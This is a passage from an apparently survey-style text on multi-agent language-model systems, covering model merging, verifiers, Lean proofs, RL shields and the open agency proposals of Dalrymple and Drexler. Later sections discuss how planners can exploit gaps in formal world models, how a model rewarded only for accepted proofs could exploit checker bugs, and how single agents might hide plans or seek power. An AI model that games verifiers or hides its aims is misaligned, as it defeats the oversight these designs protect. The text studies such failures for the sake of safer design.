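A team's advantage may come partly from making many model calls, since a single model also improves when it can make many attempts. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) audited nine studies to separate this effect from the benefit of teamwork. In 123 comparisons, a team beat one attempt by a single model. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the single model could make several attempts and combine them, usually by majority vote. Against these stronger baselines, teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average.

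In one of the nine studies, a single attempt was right 67.0% of the time, and a debate among five agents raised this to 71.5%. But a simple vote on the five answers the agents gave before debating took less computation and was right 74.7% of the time.

Debates are expensive because agents have to read one another's answers. If *K* agents talk for *T* rounds and each reads the others' latest answers, the debate uses as many tokens as

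*KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*

separate attempts, where *r* is the answer's share of the tokens in one attempt. With five agents, two rounds and *r* = 0.5, that is 20 attempts. A fair test would compare the debate with a vote among 20 answers.

When all the agents read the same prompt, talking can't give them new evidence, though it can help them use the evidence better. Agents with different evidence have more to gain from talking. Suppose three agents each know the result of a different fair coin toss, and the question is whether the number of heads is odd. One agent, or two sharing their results, can do no better than chance, but all three together can always answer correctly.

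Agents can also abandon correct answers during debate. Suppose that in each round, 30% of the agents who are wrong become right and 20% of those who are right become wrong. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows that accuracy then moves towards 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2), or 60%. A group that starts at 40% rises to 50% after one round, but a group that starts at 75% falls to 67.5%. This could help explain why strong agents often gain little from a team, although how likely a real agent is to change its answer probably depends on how many others disagree with it.

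*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) is more favourable to teams. It reports that, with up to about 20 times the computation of one attempt, voting reached 68.7%, debate 70.0% and mixture-of-agents 71.4%. Mixture-of-agents used five different models, so variety may again have helped. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) finds that single agents match or beat teams on questions that need several linked facts, if both use the same number of reasoning tokens. It predicts on theoretical grounds that teams will catch up when a single agent makes poor use of a long context.

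### How teams fail

Cemri and colleagues (2025) classified the failures they found in records of agent teams at work. As *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) summarises it, their taxonomy covers 1,642 records from seven frameworks and has 14 kinds of failure in three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents and inadequate checking of the result. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes their conclusion that better models alone won't fix all of these failures, because a badly organised group of capable members can still fail. An early version of the study, covering 150 tasks, found that clearer roles and better orchestration weren't enough either, according to the review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). The classification doesn't show that a single model would have succeeded where the teams failed.

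*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two failures in forecasting. In one, criticism from the other agents suppressed a correct minority view. In the other, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. The Conductor's access lists could prevent the first failure by keeping workers apart until the last step, but they would not prevent the second, since a worker that sees an earlier answer may still accept it without checking.

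Teams whose members serve different people have further problems. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compares such teams with those that Cemri and colleagues studied, which shared an orchestrator and a workspace. Some failures arise only when agents have private information or separate employers, as when a traveller's agent negotiates with a hotel's agent. Sharing everything would be a mistake in that negotiation, because the hotel's agent would learn the traveller's maximum price.

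### Tasks that gain from division

Some kinds of search also divide well among agents, as financial research does. In *AIRA_2* (2026), many agents try variations on a solution in parallel, without waiting for one another. The best number of agents grows with the square root of the computing budget, so doubling the budget calls for about 1.4 times as many agents, each running about 1.4 times as long. The researchers say this result is specific to their design.

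Programming with machine-checked proofs is another good case. The system in *WybeCoder* (2026) splits a proof into smaller goals. With GPT-5, giving one team more calls was better than starting a second, independent team until the budget reached about 1,200 calls. For agents that worked in sequence, a fresh start was better after only about 22 calls. This is probably because a proof checker can test each piece, so a mistake in one doesn't affect the others unnoticed.

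A small orchestrator won't suit every team. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) tested agents that operate a phone and found that the central role needed the strong model. Using a model with 8 billion weights in all the other roles made no significant difference to success and cut the cost per task from $1.26 to $1.12. The Conductor instead puts the small model in charge. This works partly because its test questions are self-contained, so the workers do most of the reasoning after one short plan, whereas a phone agent's central model has to respond to a changing screen.

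In the travel agent, several models could search for hotels in different cities at the same time. Rebooking a trip after a missed flight is less suited to parallel work, because the new arrival time determines which nights to book, so one model can't start on the hotel until another has settled the flight.

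## Merging separately trained agents into one set of weights

An orchestrator such as the Conductor keeps its workers separate, so one request may require running several large models. Someone who has the weights of specialist models can try to merge them into a single model, which takes no more compute to run than one specialist. A simple merge needs only arithmetic on the weights and no further training.

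Let θ₀ be the weights of the base model from which every specialist started, and θᵢ the weights of specialist *i*. The specialist's change, often called its task vector, is τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀. The merged model is

θ = θ₀ + Σ λᵢτᵢ

where λᵢ sets how much of each change to add. Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.56 in a specialist trained to plan trips and 0.46 in one trained to write letters. The changes are +0.06 and −0.04. With both λs at ½, the merged weight is 0.51.

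Merging weights makes sense only if the weight in a given position does roughly the same job in every specialist. This is usually true of most weights when the specialists were fine-tuned from a common base. Two networks trained from different random starts might detect dates with different neurons, so averaging their weights would mix a date detector with something unrelated. The specialists also need the same tokenizer and the same architecture, because weights from different architectures don't line up.

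Even specialist models that share a base model can merge badly. Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026) tested 22 merges in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, and seven performed far below the base model. In one case, a mathematics specialist and a programming specialist scored 84.4% and 81.8% on a test of school mathematics, but their merge scored 22.0%.

Lee and colleagues could often predict a collapse from the weights alone by measuring how much the specialists' changes disagree. In the example above, each change differs from the average by 0.05, five times the average itself. A score built from such differences flagged five of the seven bad merges and none of the 15 harmless ones. Their repair, which removes the smaller averaged changes, brought the school mathematics score back to 81.4%. The repaired merge still lost much of the specialist's skill on a harder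 mathematics test, where it scored 30.2% and the specialist scored 53.6%.

### Reinforced Agent Merging

Averaging also weakens changes that no other specialist opposes. If one of three specialists changed a weight by *d* and the other two left it alone, the average change is *d*/3. Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models*, call this signal dilution and argue that it most harms agents trained by reinforcement learning, which often changes only some of a model's weights. Developers also most want to merge these agents, because training one agent on every job at once means running all the practice environments side by side. The developers of UI-TARS-2, an agent that operates computers, trained specialists in separate environments and then merged them.

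Yuan and colleagues studied three agents that other researchers had trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Training had changed 3.2% of the weights in the coding agent, 46.2% in the tool-using agent and 54.3% in the memory agent, which handles long documents. When the team added only the changes unique to one agent to the base model, performance rose in that agent's domain and barely fell elsewhere. When they cut those changes to a third, performance in that domain dropped sharply.

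Their method, Reinforced Agent Merging (RAM), therefore treats each weight according to how many agents changed it:

- If no agent changed it, the weight keeps its base value.
- If one agent changed it, RAM adds the whole change, so *d* stays *d*.
- If two or more agents changed it, RAM averages the changes of those agents only.

A variant called RAM+ also enlarges the unique changes, to make up for what an agent loses where RAM averages. It multiplies them by

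λ = 1 + 0.1 × min(ρ, 2)

where ρ is the number of the agent's shared changes divided by the number of its unique ones. About 41% of the tool agent's changes were unique, so ρ is about 1.45 and λ about 1.14. Only 6% of the coding agent's changes were unique, which makes ρ about 15, and the cap holds λ at 1.2.

Yuan and colleagues report results on 12 tasks, four in each domain. The table gives the average score for each domain.

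| Model | Coding | Tool use | Memory | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 32.3 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 48.7 |
| The matching specialist | 40.7 | 73.6 | 78.9 | 64.4 |
| Task arithmetic (a scaled sum of the changes) | 42.1 | 61.6 | 71.1 | 58.3 |
| Best older method | 41.2 | 73.6 | 75.2 | 63.3 |
| RAM | 41.9 | 76.4 | 76.2 | 64.8 |
| RAM+ | 42.8 | 77.1 | 79.7 | 66.5 |

RAM+ did slightly better than three separate models would have if each task went to the right one. But nearly all of its advantage over the tool specialist comes from one small test, where the two scores correspond to 17 and 14 right answers out of 24. Dilution can't explain much of the coding result, since so few of the coding agent's changes were unique to it, and task arithmetic did as well as RAM on coding. The memory agent matched the coding agent at coding, so these tasks are a weak test of whether a merge preserves a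 specialist's skill.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, dispute that RAM works for reinforcement learning in general, because training had changed so many weights in two of RAM's three agents. They merged two mathematics models in which reinforcement learning had changed only about 14% and 23% of the weights. On a test of competition mathematics, the two models scored 72.5% and 80.1%, and their shared base model scored 71.5%. The RAM merge scored 53.5%, so it more than undid the training. The researchers' own method, which settles each conflict over a weight in favour of the model whose output is more sensitive to it, scored 70.8%.

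Developers usually merge agents because they can't train one jointly, so few studies compare the two approaches directly. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (McClendon, 2026) compared them using two specialists trained on easy and medium tasks in simulated apps. The specialists, their merges and a jointly trained model all completed roughly 12–16% of 168 tasks, with no statistically significant differences. This is weak evidence that merging can replace joint training, because the specialists were so similar and the scores so low. Both specialists had also changed nearly the same weights, which limited what the merging method RAM+ could do.

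### Tasks that take many turns

The tool tests that Yuan and colleagues used require several calls in a single reply. In *BACAM*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) merged the same tool agent with three other specialists and tested the result on tool tasks that take many turns. The agent merged using RAM completed 1% of these tasks, and none of the other existing merging methods got above 2%. The tool specialist completed 30% and the base model 7%.

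An agent's actions determine what it sees next, so one wrong action can lead a merged agent into a situation that the specialist would never have reached. Preserving the specialist's weight changes doesn't guarantee sensible behaviour there.

Li and colleagues therefore learn the merge from the merged model's own attempts. Their method adds one specialist at a time and gives each weight a setting *g* between 0 and 1, where 0 keeps the old value and 1 takes the new specialist's. The merged model attempts the tasks, and a second model assigns a probability to each token in those attempts. The second model is the new specialist for the new task and the previous merged model for earlier tasks. Training adjusts *g* to bring the two models' probabilities closer together, with extra emphasis on tokens that form actions.

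This raised the average success rate to 62.8%, compared with 33.2% for RAM and 64.4% for using the matching specialist each time. On the tool tasks the success rate was 38%, higher than the specialist's. But the average varied from 56.0% to 62.8% depending on the order in which the specialists joined, and the method needs working environments for all the tasks, which removes much of the convenience of merging.

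### Transplanting neurons for a role

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ARM*, present a cheaper repair, Agent-Role Merging. A role here is a kind of text that an agent has to get exactly right, such as a tool call or a final answer in a fixed format. The method has three steps:

1. A program merges the specialists in several standard ways.
2. It records which neurons respond most strongly while each model writes the text for a role, and chooses the merge whose neurons overlap most with the specialists'. If two lists of 100 neurons have 60 in common, the overlap is 60/140, or 0.43.
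3. Where the chosen merge is still weak, the program copies important neurons from the specialist, along with their connections. It leaves alone any neuron that matters for another task.

The model merged from three Qwen3-8B specialists averaged 44.6 over six tests. Picking the best specialist for each test would have given 44.2, plain weight averaging 41.8 and task arithmetic 29.3. But on τ-bench, where an agent deals with airline and shop customers, the merged model scored 28.5 even after the transplants, compared with 43.8 for the specialist.

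### Fusing adapters or switching between them

Choosing a specialist for each task can work better than averaging the specialists' weights. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that, on hard tasks with a 7-billion-weight base model, averaging only matched the best specialist overall, while sending each task to a suitable specialist did better than that.

Ge (2026), in *Agents unlock new capabilities through Switching LoRA Adapters as a Tool (SLAaaT)*, let a model switch its own adapters in the middle of a task. An adapter is a small set of added weights that a program can load or remove while the rest of the model stays frozen. Ge made up two languages, Fauxjson and Fauxthon, by swapping around the symbols and keywords of JSON (a common data format) and Python (a programming language). He trained one adapter for each language, using 20,000 examples per language,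 and a third, "fused" adapter on both sets shuffled together. The fused adapter was meant to hold both skills, as a merged adapter would, but it was trained on the combined examples rather than made by merging trained weights.

The fused adapter did best on isolated questions. It translated 44 of 50 files into Fauxjson, while the Fauxjson adapter translated 23. Its Fauxthon programs passed 360 of 500 tests, compared with 290 for the Fauxthon adapter.

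Ge then gave the model 200 tasks to carry out as an agent. In each, it had to convert a data file and write a program to process the result. The tasks came in four groups of 50, depending on which made-up languages they required.

| Set-up | Neither | Fauxjson | Fauxthon | Both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 42 | 0 | 22 | 0 | 64 |
| Fused adapter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Separate helper agents | 38 | 2 | 19 | 0 | 59 |
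| Fixed rule switches adapters | 45 | 18 | 30 | 8 | 101 |
| Model switches adapters | 45 | 37 | 30 | 4 | 116 |

The fused adapter failed every task, including the 50 that needed only ordinary JSON and Python. Ge's records show that it had lost the ability to write both, and that its Fauxthon had correct syntax but did the wrong thing. The isolated questions couldn't reveal this because they tested only the new skills. An operator who combines skills should also test the old ones, in the setting where the agent will use them.

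The fixed rule loaded an adapter according to the extension of the file the model was about to write. When the model chose the adapter itself, after seeing one example, it used the Fauxjson adapter to write Python, which the rule's author hadn't thought of. This doubled its score on the Fauxjson tasks. But it solved only four of the tasks that needed both languages. If the two halves had succeeded independently at the rates in the other columns, it would have solved about 22, so having both skills available did not mean the model could reliably combine them. With the fixed rule it solved eight, but a difference of four tasks could easily be due to chance. Ge used artificial languages, one base model and one training run, so the exact figures may not carry over to real work.

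### Combining specialists through their attempts

Developers can also combine specialists by training a new model on their outputs. Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, using the attempts a model makes at problems during reinforcement learning, called rollouts, which developers normally discard. They trained one specialist in mathematics and one in logic puzzles, then trained a fresh copy of the base model to imitate the 4,096 rollouts that each specialist produced in its last training step.

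The new model learns from the specialists' attempts without being told which ones are right. Each specialist's attempts contain right and wrong answers in their usual proportions, so a model that imitates them well will be right about as often as the specialist. Since the two sets of problems don't overlap, the model can in principle imitate both specialists without getting worse at imitating either.

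| Model | Mathematics | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| The matching specialist | 46.4% | 69.7% |
| Trained on both sets of attempts | 46.4% | 68.3% |
| TIES merge | 46.1% | 64.1% |
| Task arithmetic | 45.5% | 54.3% |
| Averaged weights | 45.4% | 30.2% |

TIES merges specialist models by dropping small weight changes and, where the specialists changed a weight in opposite directions, keeping only the changes in the stronger direction. The logic column is more informative, because the logic specialist alone already scored 43.5% at mathematics. Both skills involve answering a single question, so these results don't show that the method would avoid the failures Li and colleagues found over many turns.

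Training one model on another's attempts doesn't require the two to have matching weights. Sheng and colleagues also used the attempts of a model with 1.7 billion weights to train one with 0.6 billion, which no weight merge could do. An operator can read the attempts before training and could delete every hotel letter that accepts too high a price, although the trained model might still write one.

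Frozen specialists can also act as teachers, scoring what the student writes rather than supplying old attempts. *MAGA* (2026) uses this approach to combine specialists in operating phones, desktop computers and websites. If the student chooses the right kind of action but gets the details wrong, such as where to click, training puts extra weight on the whole action. If the kind of action is wrong, training corrects only that. The student succeeded at 51.2% of tasks on average, compared with 50.9% for the matching specialists and 48.1% for averaged weights. The method requires the correct action for each training example.

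The teachers can be earlier saved versions of the student rather than specialists in different skills. *Agentic-OPD*, by Bian, Gong and colleagues (2026), uses versions that could still solve problems the student has since forgotten, and picks whichever one solves the most of what the student now misses. On two question-answering tests, this beat the best training-free merge of the same versions by 1.7 points. On 2,000 questions examined more closely, the student regained 60 but lost 45 others, so it can be hard to restore even a model's own earlier abilities without overwriting others.

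### What the operator can no longer see

If the operator merged the travel agent's planner with its letter-writing model, the merged model could use the whole conversation when writing to a hotel, including details the planner's list leaves out, such as the traveller's bad knee.

But the list also let the operator intervene. Ordinary code could reject a booking above €150 before the writer saw it, or hide the traveller's maximum price from the model that negotiates with hotels. In a merged model, planning and persuasion share the same weights, and information passes between them as activations, which are as hard to read as the vector in a jointly trained pair of robot networks. The operator can ask the model to write out its plan, but nothing guarantees that the model will follow that plan when it writes its letters.

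Merging also makes faults harder to trace. When the models are separate, she can give the planner's list to the writer again and see which of them went wrong. To trace a fault in a merged model, she could repeat the merge without one specialist and check whether the fault disappears. Even if it does, the fault might have come from how that specialist's changes combined with another's.

Switching between adapters preserves some of the operator's control that merging removes. Ordinary code can log or refuse each switch, so the operator could block the negotiating adapter until a program had checked the bookings. But she could not limit what information each adapter receives, because they all process the same conversation, including the traveller's maximum price.

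## Checking an opaque model's output with a trusted program

An operator who can't tell how a merged model reaches its answers may still be able to check them with a verifier, a trusted program that accepts or rejects an output by a fixed rule. Cicero's filters were not verifiers in this sense, because they relied on trained models.

Verifiers are most useful when an answer is much easier to check than to find. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone given 83 and 97 can check them by multiplying, without having to trust whoever proposed them.

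Mathematicians can check proofs this way with Lean, a language that makes every step of a proof explicit. A small trusted program called the kernel checks the proof, and other programs can recheck it independently, as Lean's chief architect, Leo de Moura, explains in *Lean* (2026).

A recent example is a proof about the Fourier transform, which splits a signal such as a sound recording into its frequencies. Since 1965, computers have used a method that takes about *N* log *N* operations for *N* samples. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI proved that about *N*√(log *N*) operations are enough in a standard theoretical model, and that no method can do much better. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, reports that a blogger called Ikesan rebuilt the Lean proof within a day. The build took about four hours on one computer and found no unfinished steps or added axioms. Ikesan also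 tried an altered statement, with an exponent of ⅓ on the logarithm instead of ½, and the check rejected it.

### What a checked proof leaves to people

Lean doesn't check whether a formal statement means what its readers think it means, but the Fourier statement is short enough for an expert to read. It counts each weighted sum of two earlier values as one operation and leaves out the time spent moving data in memory, which is much of the running time on a real computer. Maier puts the largest possible saving for a million samples at a factor of four to five, and expects audio software to keep using the old method.

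Small slips can change what a statement means. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. The Xena mathematics blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) shows a plausible Lean version that uses "natural numbers", which in Lean include 0. That version is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would notice this slip because nobody could prove the statement. A slip that made the theorem too easy would be more dangerous. For example, if someone accidentally added the condition *a* = *b*, the result would be far easier to prove, and Lean would accept the proof.

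Some statements are too long to check at a glance. The company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. According to the Xena post, its writer had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all of the hardest definitions.

In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results at once. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counted complete Lean proofs for 42% of them, but noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, Xena reported that in about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with accepted Lean code could easily have assumed it did. The check still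 seems valuable, since the three papers retracted because of a sign error had no Lean code.

An accepted proof also doesn't show that the explanation beside it is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty argument that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. The argument factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead of (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). When they asked the model to translate this argument into Lean, it wrote a correct proof using the right factors, and Lean accepted it. They found milder mismatches in OpenAI's work on the equations of fluid flow, where the Lean proof sometimes proves a weaker intermediate estimate than the written paper does.

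Proofs can also supply contracts for software. De Moura describes an AI that rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and then proved the new code correct for every possible input. An operator could use such code without trusting the model that wrote it or running that model again. She would still need to know which properties were proved. For example, a proof that decompression always restores the original file would also hold for a program that never made any file smaller.

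### How a shield is built

A program needs a description of the world as well as a rule to check an action. *Training the Orchestrator* (Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues, 2026) studies systems in which language models turn a request into a formal planning problem, listing the available actions and what each one requires and changes. A planner then searches for a plan, and a validator accepts the plan only if it reaches the goal. If the language model forgot to record that a museum closes on Mondays, the validator would accept a plan to visit it on a Monday.

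Checking each action just before it happens may also be too late. A car heading for a cliff has to brake long before it reaches the edge. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, deal with this by calculating in advance which states still leave a way to keep the rule. They call the resulting program a shield, and build it as follows:

1. Engineers write a safety rule in a formal language.
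2. They write a simplified model of the environment, covering everything it might do that could affect the rule.
3. A program combines the two into a game. The agent chooses actions, and the environment may respond in any way the model allows.
4. The program starts with every state that obeys the rule. It removes any state where no action is certain to lead to another remaining state, and repeats this until nothing more drops out. The states left over are called the winning region.
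5. In each state, the shield allows only the actions that are certain to stay in the winning region.

The shield can give the agent a list of allowed actions before it chooses, or check its choice afterwards and replace a forbidden action with an allowed one. In the second arrangement, the agent can also rank several actions, and the shield picks the highest-ranked safe one. Neither arrangement requires access to the agent's internals.

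In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' examples, an agent controls the valve of a 100-litre water tank. Once open, the valve has to stay open for at least three seconds and lets in up to 2 litres a second. The shield therefore forbids opening it when the tank holds more than 93 litres. They prove that a shield built this way interferes as little as possible, because it forbids an action only if some environment that fits the model could then force the agent to break the rule.

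### A robot on nine squares

Suppose a robot has to cross this grid without touching the lava.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start | Ice | Goal |
| 2 | Floor | Ice | Floor |
| 3 | Floor | Lava | Floor |

The robot can wait or move one square up, down, left or right. On ice, it may slide one square down whatever it tries to do. The program first removes B3, because it is lava, which breaks the rule. It then removes B2, where any action might slide the robot into the lava, and B1, where any action might slide it to B2. The program keeps the other six squares because the robot can stay on any of them by waiting.

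At the start, the shield allows the robot to wait or move down. If the robot's model outputs a move to the right, the shield might make the robot wait instead. The robot will never touch the lava, but it will never reach the goal either, because every route crosses column B.

A shield that tolerates some risk would be more useful here. A robot that crosses by the top row touches the lava only if it slides twice in a row. If the chance of a slide is 10%, the top route has a 1% risk and the middle route has a 10% risk, so a shield with a 5% limit would allow the top route and forbid the middle one. But if the real chance of a slide is 30%, the top route has a 9% risk, which exceeds the shield's limit.

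Researchers often test shields on grids like this. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a program generates the model from the simulated environment, so the two should match. A program can't generate a model of a real kitchen this way, because a real kitchen has no source code.

### When the model of the environment is wrong

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the agent can break the rule only after the environment does something the model excluded. Their construction counts any such event as a win for the agent, so from then on the shield allows every action. If a person pushed the robot onto the ice, the shield could therefore stop protecting it while it was in danger.

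The travel agent could use a shield to avoid stranding a traveller. If the traveller has €500 left and a flight home never costs more than €300 in the model, the shield would block any other purchase above €200. But during a strike, the flight might cost €450, and a traveller who had spent the permitted €200 couldn't get home.

Engineers can estimate the environment's probabilities from data, but a best guess isn't enough because the true values may be worse. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) calculate a range for each probability and build the shield for the worst case within those ranges. If the robot slid twice in 20 trials on the ice, the best guess is 10%, but their formula gives a 95% range of about 1% to 32%. At 32%, the top route carries a 10% risk, so a shield with a limit of 5% would forbid it. With 200 slides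 in 2,000 trials, the upper end of the range falls to about 11% and the risk falls to 1.3%, so the shield would let the robot cross.

In three kinds of small simulated environment, shields based on best guesses often missed the required safety level when data were limited. The worst-case shields met it, but with lower rewards. For one version of Pacman, small samples left the ranges so wide that no shield could meet the requirement. Each safety score came from only 15 test episodes, so the guarantee depends mainly on the proof.

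No number of trials can show that an event the robot has never seen is impossible. For their proof, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume either that engineers know which events can happen or that every possible event has at least some minimum probability. A rare disaster could violate the second assumption.

*Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a system that detects violations of its assumptions and repairs its formal specification while it runs. This could protect a robot after the system detects an unexpected patch of ice, but the system might not detect the ice until the robot has an accident on it.

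### Ruling out bad outputs and getting good ones

A verifier limits what a system can output, while steering changes what the model tends to produce. Let *p*(*y*) be the probability that a model proposes output *y*, and *P*(*A*) the total probability of all the outputs the verifier accepts. If a program keeps asking until the verifier accepts something, each acceptable output appears with probability

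*p*(*y*) / *P*(*A*)

The verifier raises the probability of every acceptable output by the same factor, so it does nothing to favour the best ones.

Suppose that out of every 100 hotel letters, 10 are good, 60 are harmless but useless and 30 offer too much money. A perfect price check removes the 30, which raises the share of good letters from 10% to only about 14%. To get more good letters, the operator has to write a better prompt, train the model or find a way to check for quality. In mathematics, an output that passes the check is usually also useful, because any valid proof of the right theorem will do. But if the model finds a valid proof once in a million attempts, the program will have to check a million attempts on average to find one.

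A verifier can help with steering if its verdicts are used as training data. Mangannavar and colleagues trained a small orchestrator on runs that ended in a valid plan. The orchestrator matched or beat a prompted GPT-5-mini in the same role and cut the cost of orchestration from $0.18 to $0.004 per task. The trained model is better at getting plans accepted by the verifier, so training does not fix anything missing from the formal problem.

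### Dalrymple's open agency architecture

David Dalrymple, writing as davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), proposed a similar approach for AI powerful enough to change the world. (Eric Drexler uses a similar name for a different proposal.) He wanted a system that could end the period of acute risk from AI without causing a catastrophe of its own. The architecture separates jobs that developers often train a single model to do:

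1. AI services build a formal world model from scientific data, and people review it much as programmers review code.
2. Other AI services help people express what they want, and what they want to avoid, in the terms of that model.
3. A planner looks for a policy that does well by those standards, while a verified program searches for ways it could go wrong. The people affected then decide whether to deploy it.
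4. In operation, the policy makes high-level decisions and gives short, time-limited tasks to other models that deal with the details in real time.

Dalrymple cites the precedent of MuZero, a game-playing program that learns a model of a game and plans with it. But MuZero's designers didn't train its model to be readable, so this part of the proposal is more speculative.

His world model would be a set of possible models, *S*, because nobody will know every probability exactly. A policy π passes only if its risk is acceptable in all of them:

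for every *M* in *S*, the probability of harm under π is at most *p*

The worst-case shield for the icy grid does this calculation on a tiny scale, with every slide probability between 1% and 32% as a possible model.

The plan rests on four hypotheses:

- **Scientific sufficiency:** AI can learn a world model that is accurate enough about the things that matter and that a group of people can fully understand.
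- **Deontic sufficiency:** People can find a set of understandable warning signs such that keeping them all near zero makes human survival very likely, and some feasible plan can do this.
- **Model-checking feasibility:** A formal program can prove limits on what a trained policy will do, soon enough for developers to switch to this approach.
- **Time-bounded optimisation:** Developers can give the policy a time limit, perhaps a few decades, so that it doesn't fix the future permanently.

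Dalrymple found all four plausible and thought that if any failed, people would find out before deployment, so the result would be "a flop rather than a catastrophe". This seems right for model checking, because a missing proof is easy to notice. The argument is less convincing for the first two. A world model that leaves out a hazard could still yield a valid proof of safety, just as Lean will accept a proof of the wrong theorem.

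In March 2024, Dalrymple added a note to the draft saying that his programme thesis for ARIA, a British government research agency, had made it largely outdated. He still considered the programme, Safeguarded AI, an open agency architecture. ARIA also gave a seed grant to one of the researchers who developed the worst-case shields.

Progress in machine-checked proof since then makes part of the third hypothesis look more plausible. Xena reports that Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines, so AI can now write proofs longer than any person could write alone. But proving a theorem, or the correctness of a compression library, is different from proving how a trained neural network will act in a changing world. The first two hypotheses also depend on people understanding what the proofs are about, and longer proofs don't help with that.

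### Objections to the architecture

Critics of proposals like this have argued that a formal model can't be used to prove anything about the real world, because a model is not the same as the thing it describes. Dalrymple once made this criticism too, but now agrees with the AI researcher Stuart Russell that good enough models are plausible. He expects that most of the necessary science already exists, and he would allow for what remains unknown by using a large set of models.

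Experience with shields gives some reason to doubt this approach. According to *RECREG* (2026), classical shields are practical only for known environments or simple safety rules. A larger set of models covers more surprises but also rules out more plans, as it did for the robot on the ice. The approach looks much more promising for a water tank than for a world where people react to the system. When a commenter called the plan far too ambitious and suggested starting with much simpler worlds, Dalrymple agreed.

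Formal specifications may also leave out things that people care about. One objection raised in the discussion of Dalrymple's proposal is that people are bad at judging formal statements even a few hundred lines long, and might do better to judge plans informally. Dalrymple replies that informal judgements are inconsistent, and that a specification doesn't have to contain everything people value. It could limit the worst outcomes and guarantee a minimum standard of living, much as laws prohibit certain acts without describing a good life. He accepts that humanity would eventually need something more ambitious.

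To find omissions, some of his AI services would look for outcomes that satisfy the current specification but people would probably hate. This should catch many mistakes, but people would still have to recognise the problem when they saw it. He also points out that at least three people have reviewed each line of Google's code. But reviewers of ordinary software can learn from its failures in use, whereas there might be no second attempt at a specification for a world-changing AI.

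A capable planner makes any remaining gap in the world model more dangerous. Suppose one acceptable plan in a million exploits a hazard that the model leaves out. A planner that picked acceptable plans at random would almost never choose such a plan, but one that searches for the highest score will choose it whenever it scores best. A commenter on the proposal called this adversarial pressure on the theorem.

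The main reply is that at least one model in the set should reveal the harm, so the plan would fail the worst-case test. This works only if the set is broad enough. Dalrymple would also use AI to speed up the checking, through methods in which a bad suggestion can waste time but can't make a false result pass. This holds even for deliberately misleading suggestions, as long as the checker is sound.

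Even a small, widely used checker can have faults. In July 2026, Lean (2026) announced a repair to its kernel. Before the repair, a malicious program could have made the kernel accept a proof of any statement, true or false. A separate checker didn't have this fault, but Ramana Kumar, who discovered it, showed that a single proof could exploit both it and an unrelated fault in the second checker. If developers rewarded a model only for getting proofs accepted, the model would get the same reward for finding such a combination as for finding a real proof.

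## Drexler's open agencies and the objections to them

Some questions, such as whether a factory is in the right place, can't be checked against a fixed rule as a proof can. The engineer Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, would handle such questions as large organisations do, by dividing the work among people who check one another. AI models would do many of the jobs. No single model would have to be fully trustworthy, and its builders wouldn't have to understand how it works inside.

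Drexler set out the basis for this idea in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He pictured very advanced AI as a growing collection of services, such as translation and engineering design, where researchers had usually pictured one mind with goals. One of the services would be developing new services. Together they could eventually do anything a single superintelligent agent could. The collection itself wouldn't have to be an agent, though some of its products would be.

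Drexler, in *The Open Agency Model* (2023), then described how to organise such services for a large task.

| | Single agent | Open agency |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Inside the agent, and may include gaining power | People supply them to several models as prompts |
| Plans | May stay inside the agent, where nobody can read them | Several models write them, and independent evaluators help people choose |
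| Actions | The agent carries out its own plan | Different agents each carry out a limited step |
| Control | People face a powerful and possibly deceptive agent | Independent monitors report problems, and people revise the plan |

His case for safety rests on five premises:

1. A large task divides into proposing plans, choosing one, carrying it out and monitoring the results.
2. Different models can fill these roles even if nobody can read their internals.
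3. The plans that pass between the roles have to be readable, because other parts have to act on them.
4. A task with a fixed budget and deadline gives a model little reason to seek power or hide its aims.
5. Models with different training and opposing jobs won't cooperate to deceive people.

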